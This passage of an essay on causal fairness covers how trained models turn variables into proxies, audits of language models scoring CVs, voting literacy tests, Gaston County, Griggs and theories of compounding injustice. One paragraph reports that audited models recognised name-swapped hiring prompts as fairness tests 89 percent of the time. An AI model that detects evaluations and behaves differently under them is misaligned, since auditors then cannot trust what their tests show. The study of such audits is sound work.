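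The lottery result depends on two strong conditions. Fairness must hold separately for every set of applicants with the same race and score, and a change of race must be able to turn any score into any other. If a change of race added the same number of points to everyone's score, the committee could use cut-offs that differed between races by that number. In the linear hiring example, the correction is a uniform shift of this kind, adding 10 points to every minority applicant's score. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such shifts to be rare in practice. The committee could also avoid a lottery by ranking applicants on a measure of preparation that the unfair path did not affect, if it had one.

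The broader theorem assumes that decision-makers rank applicants within each group the same way and disagree only about diversity. It also requires the unfair effect to be exactly zero in at least two categories of applicants, each containing members of every group. Zhang and colleagues limit only the average effect for each group and allow up to 5 points, so the theorem does not cover their repair. Their method could still produce a dominated policy, but one would have to check each case.

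Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest dropping the constraint, counting diversity as one of the aims, and choosing the policy with the best expected results. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate those results and to find out what people prefer. Under their assumptions, every policy that is not dominated sets a cut-off for each racial group, but the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

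Their argument also judges a policy by its results. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) describes consequentialism as roughly the view that only outcomes matter, and lists the difficulty of adding up benefits to different people among its problems. Someone who rejects this view could say that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of a biased test, even if respecting this right produces fewer graduates. But the lottery does little to protect that right either, because an applicant who would have won a place on a fair test gets only the same chance as everyone else.

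## How trained models turn ordinary variables into proxies

A model trained on past decisions can give a variable an unfair influence that it didn't have on those decisions. This often happens because race or sex was left out of the model's inputs.

### A degree that stands in for sex

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, imagine a company that trains a model to predict its reviewers' scores for job applicants using only each applicant's degree. Every applicant has a degree in either mathematics or statistics. The reviewers give 5 points for either degree, but they unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80 percent of the mathematicians, and women 80 percent of the statisticians.

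A model trained to minimise its average squared error learns to predict the average score of people with the same inputs:

- Mathematics: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
- Statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The model therefore scores statisticians lower, although the reviewers never did. With equal numbers of men and women, and of the two degrees, the scores are:

| Applicant | Reviewers' score | Model's score |
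|---|---|---|
| Man, mathematics | 6 | 5.6 |
| Man, statistics | 6 | 4.4 |
| Woman, mathematics | 4 | 5.6 |
| Woman, statistics | 4 | 4.4 |
| Average man | 6 | 5.36 |
| Average woman | 4 | 4.64 |

If women chose degrees in the same proportions as men, the model would score them (0.8 − 0.2) × (5.6 − 4.4) = 0.72 points higher on average. The reviewers would score them exactly as before. Ashurst and colleagues call the difference between these two results a *path-specific introduced effect*. For a set of paths π, it is:

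introduced effect = |effect of A on the model's score along π| − |effect of A on the label Y along π|

Here the label Y is the reviewers' score, and the introduced effect through degree is 0.72 − 0 = 0.72. An analyst looking only at the reviewers' scores could reasonably accept the path from sex through degree, because a degree is a sensible thing to ask about and the path had no effect on those scores. In the model, however, the same path transmits part of the reviewers' bias.

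An auditor who compared only the averages for men and women would see the gap shrink from 2 points to 0.72. That is an improvement for women as a group, but the model spreads the remaining penalty arbitrarily. A man with a statistics degree falls from 6 to 4.4 because most people with his degree are women, whom the reviewers marked down.

This can happen even when the labels are fair. Suppose the reviewers treat men and women alike and give extra points for coding experience, which the job requires and which more of the men have. If the model's inputs include the degree but not coding experience, it again gives statisticians lower scores because most of them are women. A woman who studied statistics and codes well then gets a lower score because fewer women than men have coding experience.

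A model can also magnify a small existing effect. In another of Ashurst and colleagues' examples, 51 percent of mathematicians and 49 percent of statisticians pass a hiring test. With the same shares of men and women as before, the pass rates of the sexes differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A model that must predict either "pass" or "fail" and is trained to maximize accuracy predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points.

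### Using the introduced effect to identify a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which variables are proxies. Ashurst and colleagues suggest using the introduced effect as evidence, since a variable may be acting as a harmful proxy if it carries more of the influence of sex in the model than in the labels. This works well in the example, where the degree helps predict the reviewers' scores only because it indicates sex. That also makes the degree a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition.

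But an introduced effect of zero doesn't rule out discrimination through a variable. If the reviewers had marked down statistics because women study it, a model that copied them would have an introduced effect of zero. The same is true of a model that learns from loan officers who redlined, because their decisions already contain the effect through postcode.

The introduced effect can also be positive when the model isn't using the degree as a proxy for sex. Suppose that an interest in computers leads people of both sexes to study mathematics and to learn coding. The degree then predicts coding experience within each sex, so it helps the model for a reason unrelated to sex. But the degree doesn't cause the coding experience, so the path through degree has no effect on the labels, and the introduced effect is positive. A test like Huang and Hooker's, which adds sex to the model's inputs, can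 distinguish this case from one where the degree is a proxy for sex.

Measuring an introduced effect usually requires the causal graph, with the difficulties that involves. The graph alone can rule out an introduced effect but can't confirm one. Ashurst and colleagues generated random causal models in which training could widen the total gap between groups, to see how often it did. The gap widened by more than 0.01 in 20 percent of 1,000 models with yes-or-no predictions, and in 16 percent of another 1,000 whose predictions were expected values.

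### Where the weight of a missing attribute goes

The same thing happens in ordinary regression. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, consider loan clerks who set interest rates by salary and race and pay no attention to zip codes:

Rate = β₀ − salary − race

Suppose race is coded as +1 for white applicants and −1 for all others, and the two groups are equal in size. Salary and zip code are also scores with mean 0 and variance 1, and the zip code score is higher in wealthier neighbourhoods. Salary is unrelated to the other two variables, while zip code and race have a correlation of r.

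Suppose that an analyst drops race and fits a regression on salary and zip code. The regression can't use race, but it can reduce its errors by predicting race from the zip code. The slope of the best linear prediction is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the zip code score, which is r in this case. The fitted model is therefore:

Predicted rate = β₀ − salary − r × zip code

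The clerks gave the zip code no weight, and the model gives it a weight of r. The average zip code score is r for white applicants and −r for the others, so the predicted rates of the two groups differ by 2r × r = 2r². The clerks' rates differed by 2. In the degree example, with mathematics coded as +1 and statistics as −1, the correlation between degree and sex is 0.6, and the same formula gives 2 × 0.6² = 0.72.

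A single weak proxy restores little of the original gap, but several together can restore most of it. A variable with a correlation of 0.4 restores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 of the original 2-point gap. Five such variables, if unrelated to one another, restore 5 × 0.32 = 1.6. Deleting one of them, say the zip code, still leaves a gap of 1.28. Grabowicz and colleagues note more generally that a model with enough legitimate-looking data can often find a surprisingly accurate substitute for a protected attribute. Banning one redlining variable at a time may therefore do little to reduce the gap.

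Some training methods meant to make models fair also create proxies. In one of Grabowicz and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depended on one variable, which was correlated with the protected attribute, and a second variable had no effect. Methods that forced the groups to have similar approval or error rates produced models that relied more on the second variable as its correlation with the attribute rose, because it helped them meet the constraint while still using the first. Ashurst and colleagues warn that suppressing an effect along an unfair path during training can shift it onto a path that the analyst has labelled fair.

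### Training with the attribute and then removing it

If the model of the reviewers' scores also receives each applicant's sex, the degree does not improve its predictions. The model learns to give men 6 and women 4, as the reviewers did. It no longer uses the degree as a proxy for sex, but it now discriminates by sex directly.

Grabowicz and colleagues add a second step. After training with the attribute, they replace each prediction with its average over the whole population's values of the attribute:

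final score(x) = Σ P(A = a) × score(x, a)

Here x stands for the applicant's other features. In the degree example, everyone gets (6 + 4)/2 = 5, whatever their sex or degree. In the loan example, the final rate is β₀ − salary, and the zip code has no weight. The company needs people's sex or race to train the model, but not to use it. Two applicants with the same features always get the same score.

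The researchers compared this method with several others on COMPAS, a German credit dataset and the Adult census data. The method removed the influence of the protected attribute and kept the influence of the two variables most correlated with that attribute close to its level in the full model. Most of the other methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they lost accuracy and either used the attribute or changed the influence of at least one of those two variables. The researchers had deliberately worsened the racial bias in COMPAS by deleting 500 records of African Americans who did not reoffend. All the models were simple logistic regressions, so the tests provide little evidence about complex models.

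Averaging works in these examples because the bias is in the labels. It doesn't help when the labels are fair and a feature is biased, as in the music course where the first test marks women down and the final test doesn't. Ashurst and colleagues put numbers on a version of that example. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. In the final test, 95 percent of high-aptitude students and 5 percent of the others pass. In the first test, 5 percent of low-aptitude students pass, along with all the high-aptitude men but only 90 percent of the high-aptitude women. The best predictions of passing the final test are then:

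| Result in first test | Model without sex | Model with sex, women | Model with sex, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Failed | 9.5% | 13.6% | 5.0% |

Men and women are equally likely to pass the final test, but the model without sex predicts a chance of passing that is about 4 percentage points lower for women on average. The model with sex removes this gap by allowing for the bias in the first test. Ashurst and colleagues prove more generally that a model never widens the average gap between groups if it predicts the expected label as well as its inputs allow and the attribute is one of those inputs.

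This improvement leaves some individuals worse off. The prediction falls slightly for a woman who passed the first test and by almost half for a man who failed it. The model also carries the same legal risk as correcting applicants' features, because it treats the sexes differently. Averaging over sex would avoid that risk, but everyone who passed would get a prediction of 90.5 percent and everyone who failed would get 9.3 percent, and the 4-point gap would return. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting a biased feature before the model uses it. For the music test, that would require either the student's sex or some other information about aptitude.

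An analyst therefore has to find out whether the bias is in the labels or in a feature before deciding how to use the attribute. If the labels are biased, training with the attribute and then averaging it out is the better remedy. With a biased feature, the model may need each person's attribute as an input when it makes predictions.

### Language models that score CVs

A company that uses a language model to screen job applications has less control over what the model has learned. Before it processes any CVs, the model was trained on an enormous amount of text, including many names and what has been written about people with those names. Deleting an applicant's sex from the CV doesn't remove what the model learned from that text.

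Yu and colleagues built PopResume to measure which parts of a CV transmit the influence of sex and race. They started from American census data on people aged 18 to 44 who worked as nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants or construction labourers. Each artificial applicant has the sex, race, age, state and education level of a real census record, and a statistical model generates a plausible number of years of experience. First names come from official records for people of the same sex and age, and surnames from census tables for people of the same race. Fixed rules then turn each of the 60,884 profiles into a CV.

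This construction preserves the real connections between sex, race and qualifications, which the usual audit removes by putting different names on the same CV. Researchers can therefore study effects through education and experience as well as through names. The redlining variables are name and address, but the address gives only the state, so the study can't detect a model that redlines neighbourhoods within a city.

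Four models scored the CVs from 0 to 100 as text, and four scored them as images, with and without a photograph. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was in both groups, so there were seven different models in total. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format make 120 cases. Yu and colleagues counted an effect as present if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

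| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Effects through both qualifications and name or address | 53 of 120 |
| Effect through name or address only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |
| Direct effect although the CV did not show the attribute | 49 of 80 |

A case can appear in more than one row. Most effects were small, often less than 1 point out of 100, but a small difference can still decide who gets an interview if many applicants score close to the cut-off.

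Comparing average scores can miss effects that cancel each other out. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, men averaged only 0.03 points lower than women with the same background. But the estimated effect through qualifications favoured men by 1.6 points, while the estimated effect through name and address favoured women by 0.8 points and the estimated direct effect favoured women by 0.9.

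### A direct effect with no direct route

The 49 direct effects are the most surprising result, because neither the text CVs nor the images without photographs included anyone's sex or race. At the 95 percent level, chance would produce about four false findings in 80 cases. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer sex or race from details such as names or education, and then use it directly in the score.

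This explanation doesn't fit the definition of a direct effect. If a model infers a woman's sex from her first name, the influence runs along the path Sex → Name → Score, which is an effect through a redlining variable. A direct effect needs a route that avoids name, address, education and experience, and the researchers' rules for writing the CVs don't seem to provide one. Apart from these four variables, the text depends on occupation, random choices and age, which the estimates adjust for. If the estimates used everything the models read, the direct effect should be zero in all 80 cases.

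The estimates used much less than that. To make the calculations more stable, Yu and colleagues grouped the detailed values before estimating the effects:

- First names became typically male, typically female or neutral, with a threshold of 75 percent, and also received a category for the typical age of their bearers.
- Surnames became Asian, Black, White or neutral, with a threshold of 50 percent.
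- States became four regions.
- Seven levels of education became three.

The language models received the full name, but the estimator used only the name's group. Suppose 1,000 women have "typically female" names. No man has the names of 900 of these women, and 25 men share names with the other 100. Suppose also that a model gives 70 points to a CV with an exclusively female name and 72 to one with a shared name. The women in the group then average 70.2 points and the men average 72. An estimator that treats all these names as the same counts the 1.8-point gap as a direct effect of sex, although the model responded only to names.

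Discarded information about names is therefore a plausible source of the direct effects, but we can't tell from the published figures how many of them it explains. Merging education levels could also contribute, since it puts associate's and bachelor's degrees in the same group. There are also few men with typically female names, so any estimate of how a model would score them is unreliable.

The problem affects more than the 49 cases. The direct and indirect effects must add up to the total, so an error in the direct effect causes an equal and opposite error in the indirect effects. When Llama 3.1 8B scored accountants, the estimated direct effect favoured men by 3.4 points, while the effect through name and address favoured women by 3.0. If the whole direct effect actually passes through names and addresses, these variables together favour men by 0.3 points. The counts of cases with an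 effect through only one kind of mediator may also be too low, since a false direct effect excludes a case from both counts.

Some of the findings still hold. For the software developers, moving the direct effect to name and address gives women a 1.7-point advantage, which still cancels the 1.6 points that men gain through qualifications. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their method against models with a known bias, and propose building such models. The 80 cases without photographs already offer a partial check, because the correct direct effect is known, and the method doesn't do well on them.

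A photograph creates a direct route because it shows the applicant's sex and race without going through any of the four mediators. InternVL2-8B, one of the models that read images, gave male construction labourers an average advantage of 0.07 points without photographs and 7.2 points with them. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. The artificial photographs may also have differed in hairstyle, glasses and other details, so some of the increase could come from those differences.

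### Audits of newer models

PopResume appeared in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2023 to 2025. Other researchers have since tested newer models, mostly by changing only the name on a CV. Because the researchers choose the names, any systematic difference in the results must come from the names, so they don't need an estimator to separate the paths. However, these tests can't measure effects through education or experience.

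Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with white names for a phone interview 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which Yu and colleagues also tested, showed the largest difference. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear difference. The results for sex were similar, as GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men and most later models favoured women.

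So a name can remain a proxy even when its effect changes direction. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to train models to behave well caused the change, but they compared finished models, so they couldn't test that explanation.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups of names was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models rated job applicants one at a time, Black names had a slight advantage of 0.047 points on a 1-to-5 scale. When the models ranked several candidates together, being listed first mattered at least as much as any difference between groups.

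Their study also shows how easily an audit can go wrong. When applications were identical except for the names, the models gave every candidate the same rank. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used candidates of different quality, balancing the names across quality levels. With these candidates, the models mentioned unprompted that the request was a fairness test only 2 percent of the time. The disguised rankings could rule out a penalty of the size an earlier study had reported in hiring, but not in lending or medical care.

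These results suggest that names have little influence on hiring scores in some current models, but they don't show that the models ignore race and sex. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that a name is a weak signal and that their findings may not apply to dialect, photographs or explicit statements. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) audited six freely available models and found that stereotypically masculine wording in a job advertisement lowered female candidates' scores, and that an explicit label for the candidate's group was the main cause of the differences in scores. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that names are also hard to interpret because a name rarely points to only one attribute. A difference in scores between two names may partly reflect what they suggest about social class.

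### Choosing the paths before the model writes

Language models also generate fictional people, for example when a public agency needs artificial applicants to test its software. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) describe an analyst who supplies an applicant's sex and age and asks for a story that includes the applicant's education, job and salary. The analyst wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts differences that arise through education.

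Their method, published in October 2026, does not let the language model choose these details. It identifies the variables in the request, finds data on a real population, and obtains a causal graph from a library or another language model. The user then chooses which effects to remove and which variables may carry a difference. The method adjusts the population data accordingly, draws a set of values from it, and prompts the language model to write a story with exactly those values. It then checks that the story contains them.

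The approach can also stop a variable from revealing the attribute. Suppose the analyst supplies an age, a degree and a salary and asks for the person's sex. An ordinary model might predict "male" from a high salary. If the analyst has removed every effect of sex, the method chooses the sex as if it had been given only the background variables, in this case age, so the salary can't act as a proxy.

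Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models on three American surveys and one artificial population. When they removed every effect, the confidence interval for the remaining gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed education to carry a difference in salary, a larger gap remained, as they intended.

The method depends on representative data and a credible graph, and Okanović and colleagues warn that an expert may need to correct a graph proposed by a language model. Their rule also accepts any path that contains a permitted variable, regardless of the order of the variables, so an invented bank could still redline. The tests covered invented people whose details the method could choose freely. A company that scores real applicants can't generate new degrees and salaries for them, so it still has to find out how its model uses their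 real ones.

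## The cause of the difference: literacy and choice of department

People who object to a reading test often object to the reason one group reads less well than another. In the graph Race → Literacy → Job offer, they object to the arrow from Race to the mediator, Literacy. American courts have had to judge this kind of effect in voting rights cases.

### Literacy tests for voting

Many American states used to require people to pass a literacy test before they could register to vote. Such a test can keep Black citizens off the register along two different paths:

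- Race → Registration, if registrars mark Black applicants more harshly than white applicants who read equally well
- Race → Schooling → Literacy → Registration, if registrars mark everyone alike but Black applicants had worse schools

Registrars had wide discretion to mark harshly. vLex's *Literacy Test* mentions one who rejected a Black applicant for an "Error in spilling". Some states also made applicants explain a passage of the constitution and let the registrar judge the explanation. In *Davis v. Schnell* (1949), the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling against one such law, which gave registrars so much discretion that it was plainly a device for discriminating. Ten years later, in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections*, the Court unanimously let North Carolina require a plain reading and writing test. That test applied to voters of all races, and according to Wilson (2022),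 the Court did not infer that the state was using it to discriminate.

Suppose that 90 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants can read. A fair registrar passes everyone who can read, so the pass rates differ by 10 percentage points. A biased registrar who also fails a quarter of the Black applicants who can read passes only 60 percent of all Black applicants, so the gap is 30 points. Replacing the biased registrar with a fair one removes 20 of those points. The other 10 come from the difference in literacy, and a court that looks only for unequal treatment will leave them in place.

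### Gaston County v. United States

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 went further by suspending literacy tests in places that had them in November 1964 and where fewer than half of the adults had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. A county could reinstate its test by proving that, over the previous five years, the test had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying the vote because of race. Gaston County, North Carolina, tried this and failed, for reasons the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Gaston County v. United States* (1969).

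The county had run separate schools for Black and white children. The differences between these schools were very large from 1908 to 1929, when about 45 percent of the county's adults had been of school age.

| School year | Measure | Black schools as a share of white schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1908–1929 | Teachers' salaries | About 20% to 50% |
| 1908–1929 | Value of property per pupil | 20% to about 40% |
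| 1938–1939 | Teachers' salaries | About 70% |
| 1948–1949 | Teachers' salaries | Almost equal |
| 1948–1949 | Value of property per pupil | About a third |

In 1919, 98 percent of the white teachers but 5 percent of the Black teachers qualified for a regular certificate. The rest of the Black teachers held a permit that the state described as a stopgap until someone competent could take over. In the 1960 census, Black residents over 25 were twice as likely as white residents never to have attended school.

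The county replied that it had re-registered all its voters impartially in 1962 and had made progress in integrating its schools. The Court accepted both claims as true, but reasoned that better schools for today's children did not help their parents, and that an impartial test would "serve only to perpetuate these inequities in a different form".

The evidence was weakest on literacy itself. The census had no accurate literacy figures for counties, so the Court inferred that people with worse schooling would be less literate. Yet the county's registrars asked applicants only to copy one of three sentences from the constitution. The principal of a Black high school testified that all the Black schools could have taught any child to read and write well enough to pass. The trial court found him unpersuasive, partly because he had arrived in 1932, well after nearly half of the county's Black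 adults had started school.

The government won on this evidence because the Act placed the burden of proof on the county. Congress had in effect adopted what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's viewpoint, in which a path from race to the decision is suspect until someone justifies it.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Two years later the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to employment. Duke Power had 95 employees at a power station in North Carolina, and 13 of the 14 who were Black sued the company. It had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. From 1955 it required a high-school diploma for the better departments. On the day in July 1965 when the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted jobs outside the Labor Department.

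In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case that the Court cited, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. White employees hired before Duke Power required a diploma continued to do their jobs well without one.

The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate when it adopted these requirements, and it paid most of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. The Court cited *Gaston County* to support the point that Black workers had received an inferior education in segregated schools. The decision in *Griggs* therefore depended on the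 arrows both into and out of the mediator, and the lack of a business need was decisive.

### From unequal schooling to a redlining variable

The moral argument behind both cases can be set out in steps:

1. Unequal schooling lowered literacy among Black residents.
2. The resulting difference between the groups is unjust.
3. A decision based on literacy passes this difference on.
4. It is wrong to pass on an unjust difference without a sufficient reason.
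5. Literacy is therefore a redlining variable for that decision.

The conclusion also requires that the decision-maker have no sufficient reason to use literacy. Literacy can therefore be a redlining variable when a county registers voters but not when a publisher hires proofreaders, even if all the applicants went to the same schools.

*Gaston County* strongly supports the claim about schooling, although schools were probably not the only cause of the difference in literacy. A poor family might have taken a child out of even a good school so the child could work. If schooling explained 7 points of a 10-point difference, only those 7 points would count against the test under this argument. The U.S. Supreme Court did not separate the causes in this way. It also expressly left open what should happen if a government was not responsible for the difference.

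Hardly anyone would now defend segregated schools, but differences between groups are not always unjust. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, argues that a disadvantage with respect to one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He also objects that indirect discrimination compares group averages, whereas distributive justice concerns individuals. His first point doesn't apply to Gaston County, whose Black residents had no compensating advantages. His second is harder to answer. In the example above, 10 percent of white applicants can't read either, and some of them may also have had unjustly bad schools. The argument as stated gives them no grounds for complaint, because it starts from the difference between races. Suspending the test still helped people in their position, because it removed the requirement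 for everyone.

Whether a decision passes on the difference depends on how demanding the decision is. If every applicant can copy a sentence, a copying test passes on none of the difference, however unequal the schools were. An opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia v. United States* (1975) gives a similar reason to doubt the effect of Virginia's test, which required applicants to fill in a fairly simple form without help. A lower court had inferred a discriminatory effect because the registration rate was 10 percent lower among Black citizens than among white citizens. But in 1966, after the Act had suspended tests in much of the South, the difference in the country as a whole was 11.5 percent. The comparison shows that a gap in registration is poor evidence about one particular path, though it does not prove that the form had no effect, since Virginia's gap might have been smaller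 without it. There was some direct evidence in Gaston County, where registrars had rejected some Black applicants for failing the test and others had stayed away because they knew they would fail.

### Compounding injustice

The moral argument depends mostly on the claim that it is wrong to pass on an unjust difference. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Hellman (2017) finds an early version of this claim in a 1969 case about a paper company. The court prohibited the company's seniority system, which kept Black workers out of the better-paid jobs. In the passage Hellman quotes, the court counted such a system as continuing discrimination, except for effects that safety and efficiency made necessary.

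*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) states the principle more fully. Someone compounds an injustice by taking it or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and so making the victim's harm worse. In one example, a life insurer charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and so more likely to die. In another, an employer turns down an applicant because she lacks skills that her underfunded school failed to teach. The employer is less responsible than the state for her lack of skills. But it chose its hiring criteria knowing that some applicants had been to such schools, so in Hellman's view it shares some responsibility for the further harm.

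Someone can make a victim worse off without compounding the injustice. Suppose a shop is struggling after a robbery, and a competitor opens nearby for unrelated reasons. The competitor makes the harm worse, but a causal graph would have no directed path from the robbery to the competitor's decision to open. In Aliyah's case, a directed path leads from the injustice to the employer's decision about her.

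Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, changes the example so that there is a path from the robbery to the new branch. The competitor opens a branch wherever it finds unmet demand, and the robbery has created some. Eidelson thinks that holding back would be an act of charity, which the robbed shopkeeper has no right to expect. He makes the same point about a state that releases prisoners early if a personality test suggests they are not prone to violence. Child abuse may have affected some prisoners' results, but the state would want to know about violent tendencies even in a world without child abuse. An insurer who charges a woman more because someone abused her seems to treat the abuse as just another fact to profit from, whereas an employer who tests literacy need not have any attitude towards the history of segregated schools.

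This objection is strong for an employer whose staff need to read, since literacy would be just as useful if every school had been equally good. It is much weaker for a county that ran the bad schools and then made literacy a condition of voting, because the county can hardly treat its residents' illiteracy as independent of its own actions.

According to Eidelson, Hellman has replied that compounding an injustice is wrong even when the decision expresses no bad attitude, and that the disagreement may come down to different intuitions. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the new harm follows from the old one. Aliyah has a complaint because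 she is already unjustly disadvantaged, and she would have the same complaint if the employer rejected her for a reason unconnected with her school. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen adds that people can compound an injustice without disrespecting its victims, and that in such cases a separate "proportionality duty" fully explains what is wrong.

Eidelson accepts that people should avoid adding to the burdens of those who are undeservedly worse off, but doubts that this can justify much of discrimination law, since an employer might do more for the worst-off by hiring the most efficient staff and giving the savings to the poor. His own account concerns *patterned inequality*, which is inequality along lines of race, sex or another socially important identity. Such patterns feed stereotypes and isolate whole communities, so they do more harm than equally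 large inequalities without a pattern. Even a perfectly accurate test of ability will tend to preserve these patterns.

The three accounts give different answers about who has a complaint. The table applies them to three rejected applicants.

| Is there a moral reason against the rejection? | Hellman: compounding injustice | Eidelson: patterned inequality | Lippert-Rasmussen: further harm to the unjustly worse off |
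|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicant who can't read after segregated schooling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White applicant who can't read after unjustly poor schooling | Yes | Not on grounds of race | Yes |
| Woman who fails a needless height requirement | No, if the difference in height is biological | Yes | Only if she is already unjustly worse off |

Hellman and Eidelson also disagree about whether an analyst needs to study the arrow into the mediator, literacy. On Hellman's account the analyst does, because the account applies only if an injustice caused the lack of literacy. Eidelson writes that the case for reducing racial inequality would be just as strong if the same inequality had arisen innocently. An analyst who agrees with him has to predict how a literacy test will affect the pattern of inequality, and needs the history only to help make that prediction. A common cause of race and literacy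 would then be as worrying as an effect of race on literacy, but a method that measures only directed paths would miss it.

### The objection that almost every mediator would fail

Race has affected where Americans live, what they earn and how healthy they are, so an argument from unjust causes threatens nearly every criterion a lender could use. In Hellman's example, discrimination by employers has lowered the salary of an applicant called Darnell. The lender tries to be fairer by using credit history, health and marital status instead of salary. But low pay can damage a person's credit and chances of marriage, and discrimination can damage health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that any decision based on data about the past risks compounding injustice.

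Judge Gasch, who heard the Gaston County case in the lower court, objected that segregated schools had existed throughout the South, so if they were enough to condemn a literacy test for voters, no Southern state could ever get its test back. Congress, he argued, would surely have said so if it had meant that. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it was not setting a general rule, and that a county could still show that its segregated schools had had no appreciable effect on literacy. In practice this would be hard to show, because the Court was willing to infer the effect from poor schooling and thought that schooling in another segregated county or state would make no legal difference.

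Gasch was probably right about the consequence, but it is acceptable for voting. A county has little need to stop people who can't read from voting, and in 1970 Congress suspended literacy tests nationwide. The consequence would be much harder to accept for lending, because a lender who ignored every variable affected by racial injustice would know almost nothing about who could repay.

Hellman replies that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Perhaps it will make a difference only to applicants who fall just short of their competitors. This answers the charge that the principle would prohibit most lending and hiring. But it also means that an unjust cause is not enough to make a mediator a redlining variable, since otherwise income would always be one.

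The reply also fits badly with an all-or-nothing label. If an employer should give Aliyah's missing skills slightly less weight, it is wrong to call skills a redlining variable, which would count their whole effect as discrimination, or to call them justified, which would count none of it.

### Injustices that the decision-maker did not cause

Many people feel that employers should not have to make up for an injustice that someone else committed. Employers today did not design their applicants' education, just as Duke Power did not run North Carolina's schools.

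Gaston County could not say this, because it had provided the bad schooling and was now relying on the result. Attorney General Katzenbach had warned Congress that a fresh registration under a uniform test would make past violations of one constitutional right the excuse for violating another. The Court's reasoning therefore doesn't automatically extend to a private employer.

Hellman accepts that an employer has less responsibility than the state, but thinks it still has some. This duty concerns only what the employer does now, and the employer can choose among criteria. It is separate from any duty to compensate Aliyah for her schooling. Hellman's view seems right, if incomplete. If two tests predict performance equally well and one excludes far fewer people from bad schools, an employer has a good reason to prefer that test, even if someone else ran the schools.

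The duty becomes harder to defend when it is expensive. An insurer who stopped charging abuse victims more would have to spread the cost over its other customers, and could lose them to competitors. Hellman concludes that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. The need for such a law suggests that society as a whole should bear the cost, even if companies are in a position to act. Traag and Waltman's method of labelling arrows can record this difference. The state is responsible for the unjust arrow from race to schooling, and the employer is responsible for the arrow from literacy to the job.

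### Admissions at Berkeley

Nobody chooses to attend a segregated school, but when people do choose a mediator, there seems to be less reason to object to its effects. The most widely used example is the choice of department in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973 the university admitted about 44 percent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of 4,321 female applicants.

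In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared the admission rates of men and women within each department, because departments made the decisions. Few departments treated the sexes significantly differently, and about as many favoured women as favoured men. When the researchers combined the departments' results properly, they found a small but statistically significant advantage for women. Women had mostly applied to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. This pattern, in which a difference in a whole population disappears or reverses within its parts, is called Simpson's paradox.

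Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) give figures in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* for the six largest departments, to which 2,691 men and 1,835 women applied. The table shows what share of the men's and women's applications went to each department, and what share of its applicants each department admitted.

| Department | Share of the men who applied there | Share of the women who applied there | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
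|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% |

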